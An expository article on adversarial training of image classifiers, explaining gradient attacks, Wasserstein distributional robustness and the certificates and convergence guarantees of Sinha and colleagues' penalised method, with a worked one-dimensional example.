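# Adversarial Training With and Without Guarantees: What Is Proved and What Is Only Measured

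## Background: adversarial training and two ways to measure robustness

Adversarial training is a family of machine learning methods that train a model on inputs the training procedure alters to make the model perform badly. The aim is robustness, meaning that a small, deliberate change to an input should not change the model's answer. Most of the theory and experiments concern image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image and return a probability for each label on a fixed list.

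For most forms of adversarial training, the evidence is experimental: the trained model resists the attacks people have tried, but nobody has shown that it resists others. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues, 2017) proves a robustness guarantee for one form, provided the alterations to the inputs are small. (The 2018 conference version and the extended version of May 2020 differ in substance.) The same procedure can be run with larger alterations and often helps, but the proof no longer covers it. It is therefore an open question how much robustness adversarial training delivers where the proof does not apply, and which kinds of evidence are good enough to tell.

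### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, give a well-known case in which a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005 is added.

It matters that the noise in that example is not random. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why with a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the image has 150,000 values, every weight has size 0.01, and each value is shifted by 0.004, about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. If the direction of each shift matches the sign of its weight,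 the score moves by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6, which can easily outweigh the original image's contribution to the score. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

### Ordinary training and the adversarial version

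Ordinary training starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. For classifiers the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Empirical risk minimisation, the textbook form of training, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on $n$ training examples:

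$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

In practice, we minimize the loss by repeatedly computing its gradient with respect to $\theta$, which is the direction of steepest increase, and taking a small step the opposite way. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed, compute the gradient with respect to $x$, and change the image in that direction to increase the loss.

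Empirical risk minimisation puts no explicit demand on the inputs that lie right beside the training examples, and that is where adversarial examples live. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the demand into the objective. On a finite training set it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta, y_i),$$

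where $\delta$ is an alteration and the budget $\epsilon$ limits its size. The inner maximisation is the search for the most damaging alteration of one input while the model stays fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to the altered inputs, and the two alternate, batch by batch, for the whole of training. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives back ordinary training.

If training drove this objective close to zero, no permitted alteration could fool the model on more than a small share of the training inputs, because the maximum runs over every permitted alteration. But nobody can normally compute the maximum. A neural network's loss, as a function of the input, may have many peaks, and a search that moves uphill can stop on one of the lower ones. This also affects the outer step. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is the right gradient for the whole objective,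 but *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, warns that the theorem strictly holds only for the exact maximum. When the maximum is approximate, the practical finding is just that better searches improve training.

### Norms and the two gradient methods

The budget $\epsilon$ needs a measure of size, and the two usual choices behave quite differently. Take an image of four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1:

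$$x = (0.2,\; 0.8,\; 0.5,\; 0.4).$$

The ∞-norm of an alteration is the largest change to any single pixel. The 2-norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a four-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ∞-norm of 0.1 and a 2-norm of 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives the same 2-norm but twice the ∞-norm, so an ∞-norm budget of 0.1 permits the first alteration but not the second. The two norms can differ more on larger images. On a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has a 2-norm of 2.8. Budgets in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly. Zhao (2026) also points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that neither norm perfectly models what people perceive.

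The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss near $x$ as a flat slope and takes a single step to the edge of what the ∞-norm budget permits:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image is $(4, -2, 2, -1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method brightens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and darkens the other two by 0.1, which gives $(0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3)$. The slope predicts that the loss rises by $0.1 \times (4+2+2+1) = 0.9$. Under a 2-norm limit, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. For a length of 0.2, that step is $(0.16, -0.08, 0.08, -0.04)$, with a predicted rise of 1.0. Both steps have Euclidean length 0.2, but the second has a larger predicted rise because it makes the largest change to the pixel that affects the loss most. In the extended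 version, Sinha and colleagues chose to train against 2-norm attacks with this kind of adversary in mind, though they tested under both norms.

On a logistic regression, the simplest linear classifier, the one-step method finds the true worst case. On a neural network the slope changes along the way, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal. The projected gradient method takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

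$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step length, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the first pixel in the example goes from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.28, then 0.32, which the projection cuts back to 0.30. If the gradient at the fourth pixel changes sign after the first step, the later steps brighten that pixel again, which the one-step method cannot do. Projected gradient training is adversarial training that uses this search for the inner maximisation.

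Projected gradient descent is a much better search, but it can still miss the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might still exist.

### Moving the whole distribution

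So far the adversary, the imagined opponent who picks the alterations, has had a separate limit for each input. In distributional robustness, the adversary may instead move the entire distribution of the data, as long as the average cost of the move stays within a budget $\rho$.

The Wasserstein distance makes this exact. Think of a distribution as weight spread over points. A transport plan $M$ states how much weight travels from each point $z$ to each point $z'$, at a cost $c(z, z')$ per unit of weight, and the distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

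$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c(Z,Z')\big].$$

In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and assign an infinite cost to changing a label, so the adversary can alter only the inputs. The worst case is the highest average loss over all distributions within distance $\rho$ of the original. Some of those distributions put weight on unobserved inputs, which an adversary who could only reweight existing data would never reach.

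To see the difference, suppose a model correctly classifies three data points that lie at distances 0.5, 1.6 and 3 from the boundary where its answer changes. One adversary may move each point by at most $\epsilon = 1$. The other may move the points by different amounts, as long as the squared distances average at most $\rho = 1$, for a total of 3.

| Point | Distance to boundary | Squared cost of crossing | Limit of 1 on each point | Average budget of 1 |
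|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | crosses | crosses |
| B | 1.6 | 2.56 | stays | crosses |
| C | 3.0 | 9.00 | stays | about 2% of its weight crosses |
| Worst-case error | | | 33% | 67% |

The second adversary uses less of its budget on A and puts the difference toward B. It then has 0.19 left, enough to move about 2% of C's weight over the boundary, since a distribution can split a point's weight.

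When $\rho = \epsilon^2$, as here, every set of moves that respects the limit on each point also respects the limit on the average. The distributional adversary is therefore at least as strong, so any bound on the damage it can do also holds for the other adversary. The reverse is not true, as B shows. The two adversaries are the same only when the distance measures the largest move instead of the average one, which is the case $p = \infty$ in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). Instead of enforcing $\rho$ directly, Sinha and colleagues give the adversary a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance, and their proof requires $\gamma$ to be high enough.

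### Attacks and certificates

The key measure of robustness against any adversary is the model's worst-case error, the share of test inputs on which the adversary could cause a mistake. Computing this error exactly is possible for small networks but extremely slow, so in practice researchers find a lower or upper bound instead.

The error rate under an attack, such as the projected gradient method, is a lower bound on the worst-case error, because every altered input that fools the model is a real failure. Papers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the attack. It is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, distinguish robust accuracy from the attack success rate, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly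 before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 20 of those, robust accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%.

A certificate is a computed number that the worst-case loss or error provably cannot exceed. One simple way to get one is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel by the range of values that the budget permits and carries these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label still beats the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted alteration can change the answer. If the ranges overlap, nothing follows either way, because they include combinations of values that no actual input produces. Counting every uncertified input as an error gives an upper bound, and so

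$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{certified error}.$$

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues bounds the average loss over a whole distribution but does not guarantee the model's label for any single input. The bound on loss also implies a bound on error, because a model that misclassifies an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, and so has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on that input. If the worst-case average loss is at most 0.1, the worst-case error is at most 0.1 / 0.69, or about 14%.

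Jung and Szyller observe that a single counterexample inside the certified region refutes a robustness certificate, whereas a reported robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures, so one more does not contradict it. A stronger attack undermines the reported figure if it lowers the overall accuracy.

Training methods divide in the same way. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) explains that adversarial training uses a lower bound on the inner maximum, while certified training uses an upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that robustness still comes with a larger loss of accuracy in the best certified models than in models whose robustness is only measured.

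*From adversarial examples to training robust models* shows how far apart the two bounds can be, using two small MNIST networks that face ∞-norm alterations of up to 0.1. The first, trained with projected gradient attacks, errs on 2.8% of test images under attack, but its certified error by interval bounds is 100%, which gives no information. The second, trained by minimising the interval bound itself, errs on 7.8% under attack and has a certified error of 9.7%. The first network does better under attack but worse by certified error, so these figures do not settle which is more robust. The first network's true error might be close to 2.8%, if the interval bound is very loose, or considerably higher, if the attack misses alterations that cause errors. Only a stronger attack or a tighter bound can narrow that range.

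## Proofs: what penalised adversarial training guarantees and where it stops

Finding the worst distribution within a budget $\rho$ of the data means maximising over infinitely many candidates. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say this inner problem is what distinguishes their field from other kinds of optimisation under uncertainty. Sinha and colleagues consider the problem intractable for deep networks and an arbitrary $\rho$, so they replace the budget with a penalty. Theorem numbers and constants below come from the May 2020 extended version of their paper.

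### The penalised objective

Take one example $z_0$, an input together with its label. The robust surrogate is the highest loss an adversary can reach from $z_0$ after paying for the move:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\}.$$

Here $c$ is the transport cost, $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of that cost, and the supremum is the maximum whenever a maximum exists. The adversary keeps altering the example only while the loss rises faster than the penalty $\gamma c$. Leaving the example unchanged incurs no penalty, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss. As $\gamma$ grows, the best alteration shrinks and the surrogate approaches the ordinary loss.

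Penalised adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average surrogate,

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)],$$

where $P_0$ is the unknown distribution that produces the data. In practice the average runs over the $n$ training examples. Each example has its own inner maximisation, so a computer can work through them one at a time and never has to represent a whole distribution.

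### Duality: from a price back to a budget

Proposition 1 connects the two problems. If the loss and the cost are continuous, then for any distribution $Q$ and any budget $\rho > 0$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\,\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)]\}.$$

The left side is the worst-case average loss within the budget. The right side contains only averages of the surrogate and a choice of one number, $\gamma$. In a companion identity for fixed $\gamma$, the average surrogate equals the highest average loss an adversary can reach by moving the whole distribution, after subtracting $\gamma$ per unit of Wasserstein distance. Sinha and colleagues credit the result to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt, and add their own proof for convex costs.

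One half of the proposition is easy to prove. Take any distribution $P$ within the budget, and a transport plan that turns $Q$ into $P$ at an average cost of at most $\rho$. For weight that travels from $Z_0$ to $Z$, the definition of the surrogate gives $\ell(\theta; Z) \le \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0) + \gamma c(Z, Z_0)$. Averaging over the plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)].$$

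This inequality holds for every $\gamma \ge 0$ and every $\rho$, without any smoothness assumption. All the certificates in the paper depend on it. The harder half is that the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the bound exact.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short proof of the harder half. Let $R(\rho)$ be the worst-case average loss as a function of the budget $\rho$. Mixing two distributions in equal parts gives a distribution whose loss is the average of their losses and whose distance from $Q$ is at most the average of their distances. $R$ is therefore concave, which means its slope never increases as the budget grows. A concave curve is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, and the tangent with slope $\gamma$ meets the vertical axis at $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$. The slope $\gamma$ is the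 rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget at the point of tangency.

The argument of Zhang and colleagues also does not require continuity. It covers any measurable loss and cost, provided that the maximisation and the average can be exchanged. They also show why a budget of zero needs separate treatment. Suppose all the data sit at one point, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is 0 with no budget but 1 with any positive budget. The right side of the duality formula is continuous in $\rho$, so it does not have this jump.

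### Why a large penalty makes the inner search easy

Computing a certificate requires the value of $\phi_\gamma$, which is the maximum of $\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$ over $z$. For a general neural network, this function can have many local maxima. Sinha and colleagues' main observation is that it has only one when the penalty $\gamma$ is large enough.

Suppose first that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes at a bounded rate $L$:

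$$\|\nabla_z \ell(\theta; z) - \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|.$$

Then the loss cannot curve upward faster than a parabola with curvature $L$. Starting from any point $z$,

$$\ell(\theta; z') \le \ell(\theta; z) + \langle \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z),\, z'-z\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Suppose also that the cost is 1-strongly convex in its first argument, so that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with curvature 1:

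$$c(z', z_0) \ge c(z, z_0) + \langle \nabla_z c(z, z_0),\, z'-z\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Half the squared Euclidean distance satisfies this with equality. Now multiply the second inequality by $\gamma$, subtract it from the first, and write $f(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$. The result is inequality (4) of the paper:

$$f(z') \le f(z) + \langle \nabla f(z),\, z'-z\rangle - \tfrac{\gamma - L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

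When $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the last term is negative and $f$ lies below a downward-opening parabola drawn at any of its points, which means $f$ is $(\gamma - L)$-strongly concave. At a point where the gradient is zero, the middle term vanishes and every other point is strictly lower. So $f$ has a single peak, and gradient ascent with a suitable step length shrinks the distance to it by a constant factor per step. The threshold between the guaranteed and heuristic regimes is $\gamma = L$.

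Inequality (4) also shows how far an unfinished search can be from the top. Choosing the $z'$ that makes its right side largest gives

$$f(z) \;\le\; \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) \;\le\; f(z) + \frac{\|\nabla f(z)\|^2}{2(\gamma - L)}.$$

A search that stops early therefore still gives a provable upper bound on the surrogate, as a certificate requires. Below the threshold, the right-hand inequality is not guaranteed, and a zero gradient may only mean that the search has reached one of the lower peaks.

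In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, without the factor of one half. This doubles its curvature, so $\gamma > L/2$ would be enough, instead of the $\gamma > L$ their theorems require. But $L$ must be finite. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, violates this condition because it has a kink at zero, and finding the worst alteration for ReLU networks is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the kink with an exponential curve.

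### A worked example

A loss with a one-dimensional input shows both regimes. Let

$$\ell(z) = \sin z + 0.3z, \qquad c(z, z_0) = \tfrac12 (z - z_0)^2,$$

and let all the data sit at the single point $z_0 = 0$. The second derivative of the loss is $-\sin z$, which never exceeds 1 in size, so $L = 1$. The loss has a wave of peaks, each higher than the last, and an adversary with enough budget would like to reach a distant one.

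With $\gamma = 2$ the adversary maximises $\sin z + 0.3z - z^2$. Gradient ascent from 0 with step length 1/3 moves to 0.433, 0.547, 0.567 and 0.570, and settles at 0.571, the only peak. The surrogate there is 0.386. After two steps, the stopping bound already places the surrogate between 0.3850 and 0.3868.

The adversary's move has cost $\rho = \tfrac12 (0.571)^2 \approx 0.163$. By duality, no distribution within that distance of the data has an average loss above

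$$\gamma\rho + \phi_\gamma = 0.3257 + 0.3857 \approx 0.711.$$

This is exactly the loss at 0.571, so the certificate cannot be improved at this budget. At other budgets it still holds but is loose. At $\rho = 1$ it gives 2.39, while the true worst case is 1.41. Lowering the penalty to the threshold, $\gamma = 1$, tightens that bound to 1.65.

With $\gamma = 0.02$, the adversary maximises $\sin z + 0.3z - 0.01z^2$, which has several peaks. Gradient ascent from 0 with small steps climbs the nearest peak and stops at $z \approx 1.84$, where the objective is 1.48. The true maximum is 3.24, at $z \approx 14.15$.

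| Penalty $\gamma$ | Gradient ascent from 0 stops at | Value found | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 0.5 | 1.243 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 0.02 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 3.24 |

Suppose someone mistakes 1.48 for the surrogate and puts it into the certificate formula. Moving to 14.15 requires a budget of $\rho \approx 100.2$, for which the formula gives $0.02 \times 100.2 + 1.48 \approx 3.49$. But the loss at 14.15 is 5.25, so the certificate is false. It understates the worst-case loss at every budget from about 1.6 to nearly 400.

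The duality formula remains correct at $\gamma = 0.02$. With the true surrogate of 3.24, it gives the exact value, 5.25. The error comes entirely from the search, and nothing in the search reveals it, because the gradient is zero at 1.84 and the surface curves downward there.

Checking the curvature at the data point does not reveal the problem either, because a proof requires the curvature condition to hold everywhere the adversary might go. Sinha and colleagues suggest computing second derivatives at each training example as an approximate test of whether the inner problem is concave. In this example the second derivative at $z = 0$ is $-\sin 0 - 0.02 = -0.02$, which is negative, so the data point passes the test. Yet the search reaches less than half of the true maximum.

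In the middle row of the table, the penalty of 0.5 is below the threshold, so the proof does not apply, but gradient ascent still finds the right answer. The inner problem keeps a single peak down to $\gamma \approx 0.23$, and gradient ascent from 0 finds the highest peak down to about 0.064. The threshold is a sufficient condition, and here it is about 16 times the smallest penalty at which gradient ascent from 0 works. A plot can show this in one dimension, but nobody can draw that plot for an image with thousands of pixels, where a successful search below the threshold looks the same as a failed one.

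The example also shows why the method cannot promise a budget chosen in advance. The user sets $\gamma$, and the resulting budget is the average cost of the adversary's moves. Here it is 0.163 at $\gamma = 2$ and rises to only 0.416 at the threshold. Training against an adversary with $\rho = 1$ would therefore require a penalty in the heuristic regime. Sinha and colleagues state that they give up a prescribed $\rho$, and that against large budgets their method becomes "another heuristic".

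*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) notes that a finite convex program can compute the exact worst case at any radius if the loss is a maximum of concave functions and the reference distribution is a finite sample. It contrasts these programs with stochastic-gradient methods, which are designed for small radii. The training loss of a deep network is not generally a maximum of concave functions.

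### The training algorithm and its convergence

Algorithm 1 trains the model. At step $t$, with current parameters $\theta^t$, it does the following:

1. Draw a training example $z^t$.
2. Starting from $z^t$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta^t; z) - \gamma c(z, z^t)$ until the value is within some accuracy $\tau$ of the maximum. Call the result $\hat z^t$.
3. Update the parameters as in ordinary training, but with the altered example: $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \alpha_t \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^t; \hat z^t)$.

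If the parameters must stay inside some set, a projection onto that set follows the update. The method differs from projected gradient training in the second step, where a penalty pulls every alteration back toward the original, more strongly the farther it has gone. Projected gradient training instead lets the alteration grow freely up to a hard limit $\epsilon$. In the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, the second step uses 15 gradient steps, and training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

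Above the threshold, gradient steps can come as close as needed to the single peak, so the exact maximum that Danskin's theorem asks for is within reach. The peak also moves smoothly as the parameters change. If the gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L_{z\theta}$ when $\theta$ moves, the peak moves at a rate of at most $L_{z\theta}/(\gamma - L)$. The training objective is then smooth as well, with constant

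$$L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma - L},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input.

Theorem 2 turns this into a convergence guarantee. Let $\Delta_F$ be at least the gap between the starting value of $F$ and its lowest possible value, and let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of the gradient from a single example. With the constant step length $\alpha = \sqrt{\Delta_F/(L_\phi T\sigma^2)}$ and a large enough number of steps $T$,

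$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L_\phi\Delta_F}{T}} \;+\; \frac{4L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\,\tau.$$

The 2018 conference version by Sinha and colleagues states smaller constants, with $\sqrt8$ in place of the first 4 and 2 in place of the second. The first term of the bound on the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls at the rate $1/\sqrt T$, so four times as many steps halve it. This is the standard rate for ordinary training on a loss of this kind. The second term comes from imprecise inner searches and does not shrink with more training steps.

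Both terms grow as the penalty $\gamma$ approaches the threshold $L$, so the guarantee deteriorates well before $\gamma$ reaches $L$. For example, suppose $L$ and the three other smoothness constants all equal 1. Lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.01 then raises $L_\phi$ from 2 to 101, which multiplies the first term by about 7. The second term rises from $4\tau$ to $400\tau$.

A small gradient means that the parameters are near a stationary point, where small changes to them no longer reduce the loss to first order. That point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, and Theorem 2 does not bound the robust loss there. Its bound on the gradient concerns the average over training steps, so it applies to a step picked at random and not necessarily to the last one. The method is guaranteed to approach the global minimum only when the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression.

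Theorem 2 lets the parameters take any value and requires a single $L$ that holds for all of them. No ordinary neural network satisfies this, because scaling up the weights increases the curvature of the loss without limit. The proof uses the condition only along the path that training takes. Applying the theorem therefore requires keeping the weights bounded and knowing that $\gamma$ stayed above $L$ throughout training, which can't be established by checking only the finished model.

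Theorem 2 counts parameter updates but not the gradient steps inside each search. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, analysed a simpler scheme that takes one ascent step on the inner variable for each descent step on the parameters, with a much shorter step for the parameters. They showed that convergence does not require full inner searches. If the inner problem is smooth and strongly concave, reaching a gradient of size $g$ takes on the order of $\kappa^3/g^4$ stochastic gradient evaluations, where the condition number $\kappa$ grows as the inner curvature weakens. If the inner problem is only concave, the count rises to the order of $1/g^8$. This guarantee, too, leads only to a stationary point and needs a concave inner problem.

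### Certificates for new data

The duality bound holds for any distribution $Q$. When $Q$ is the training set, the bound certifies robustness around the training examples. Theorem 3 connects this guarantee to the distribution that matters in use, the $P_0$ from which the examples were drawn.

Suppose that the loss never exceeds $M_\ell$ in size. Then with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples,

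$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i) + e_n(t)$$

for all $\theta$, $\rho \ge 0$ and $\gamma \ge 0$ at once. The left side is the worst-case loss around the true distribution. The right side consists of the penalty times the budget, the average surrogate on the training set, and an error term $e_n(t)$ for the fact that the training set is only a sample. The bound has to hold for all parameters at once because training chooses $\theta$ after seeing the data.

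The certificate is tightest at the achieved budget. Write $T_\gamma(\theta; Z_i)$ for the altered version of training example $i$ at the peak of its inner problem. The achieved budget is the average cost of these alterations,

$$\hat\rho_n(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(T_\gamma(\theta; Z_i), Z_i\big).$$

Each surrogate is the loss on the altered example minus $\gamma$ times the cost of altering it. Adding $\gamma\hat\rho_n$ to the average surrogate cancels the costs, so the certificate is the average loss on the altered training set plus $e_n(t)$. The altered training set is a distribution within the budget, so apart from the error term, no smaller certificate is possible. This is why 0.711 was both the certificate and the loss at 0.571 in the worked example.

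Theorem 3 requires neither a smooth loss nor a trained model. A network from ordinary training can also have a certificate, though usually a worse one. If training fails to reach a good minimum, the certified loss is high but the bound still holds. As in the worked example, however, computing the certificate requires the true surrogate or an upper bound on it, which gradient steps provide in the guaranteed regime.

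The error term is the weak part for deep networks. It depends on a covering number, which counts how many loss functions one needs so that every function in the model class is close to one of them on all inputs. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $K$ as the parameters move, and the model has $d$ parameters in a set of diameter $D$, a corollary gives

$$e_n(t) = b_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,(KD + M_0)}{n}} + b_2\,(KD+M_0)\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

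where $M_0$ bounds the loss at one reference setting and $b_1$, $b_2$ are numerical constants that the paper does not specify. A network with one million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST has $\sqrt{d/n} \approx 4$ before the other factors come in. Guessing at random among ten digits has a loss of 2.3. An error term of that size tells the user nothing, and when Sinha and colleagues plot their certificates they leave it out. They regard such guarantees as satisfactory for understanding how learning behaves with enough data, but perhaps not for uses where security is essential.

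For distributional robustness, even a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ improved on an older approach, which makes the budget large enough for the true distribution to lie within it. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, explain that the required radius then shrinks only as $n^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the data. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, increasing $n$ from 1 to 60,000 would reduce this factor only from 1 to 0.986.

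Le and Malick removed the additive error by proving that once $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha/\sqrt n$, and $n$ is large enough, the worst-case loss around the training set is with high probability at least the average loss on new data. In effect, part of $\rho$ covers the sampling error. Their result applies to general costs and ReLU networks, but it only bounds the loss on unaltered new data, which is a weaker guarantee than the one sought in Theorem 3. The constant $\alpha$ is at least 48 times the largest loss times a measure of model complexity, which grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Beyond a critical radius, the bound can be no better than the highest loss that some model in the class has on any input. The difficulty with large models therefore remains, but it now lies in the required size of $\rho$ instead of an additive error.

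Theorem 4 concerns the achieved budget itself. Suppose that the inputs have norm at most $M_z$ and that the cost changes at a rate of at most $L_c$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, for all $\theta$ at once,

$$\big|\hat\rho_n(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c(T_\gamma(\theta; Z), Z)]\big| \;\le\; 4L_cM_z\sqrt{\frac1n\left(t + \log N\Big(\Theta, \frac{(\gamma - L)\,t}{4L_cL_{z\theta}}\Big)\right)},$$

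where $N(\Theta, r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ that it takes to cover the set of parameters. If the adversary moved training examples by an average cost of 0.16, it will move new examples by close to 0.16 at the same penalty, given enough data. The robustness achieved in training is then not a peculiarity of the training examples.

Unlike Theorem 3, this result depends directly on the threshold. The proof tracks how the maximiser of the inner problem moves as the parameters $\theta$ change. Below the threshold, a tiny change in $\theta$ can make the maximiser jump from one local maximum to another. As $\gamma$ approaches $L$, the radius of the balls shrinks to zero and the bound becomes infinite. For networks with many parameters, the bound also has the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ problem as Theorem 3.

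The most usable certificate avoids covering numbers altogether. Put the test set in place of $Q$ in the duality bound, and the result is inequality (15) of the paper:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i}\;\sup_{z:\,c(z,Z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_{\text{test}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i).$$

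Here $\hat P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution that gives each test example equal weight. The left expression sets a separate limit for each input, while the middle one sets only an average budget, so one computation covers both adversaries. The result has no error term and doesn't require a bounded loss, so the worked example could apply it to a loss that grows without limit.

Inequality (15) covers only the test examples at hand. Extending it to new data is easy if nobody used the test set to choose the model, because a bound for one fixed model needs no covering number. With 10,000 test examples and a loss between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, adds about 0.12 to the bound at 95% confidence. The product $\gamma\rho$ remains an obstacle. The surrogate is provable only if $\gamma$ exceeds the threshold, so a network with a large $L$ gets a useful certificate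 only for very small budgets.

### Attacks in the ∞-norm

The convergence proof requires a cost that curves upward in every direction, as the squared Euclidean distance does. The squared ∞-norm, the natural cost for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, does not meet this requirement. If the first pixel of a two-pixel image changes by 0.1, the second can change by any amount between −0.1 and 0.1 while the cost stays at 0.01. The penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction, so no value of $\gamma$ makes the inner problem strongly concave there.

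Proposition 1 still holds for this cost because it needs only continuity, but Theorem 2 does not, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Their heuristic for the inner search alternates an ordinary gradient step on the loss with a step that cuts the largest pixel changes back to a common level. They prove that the second step is computed correctly, but not that the search finds the worst alteration.

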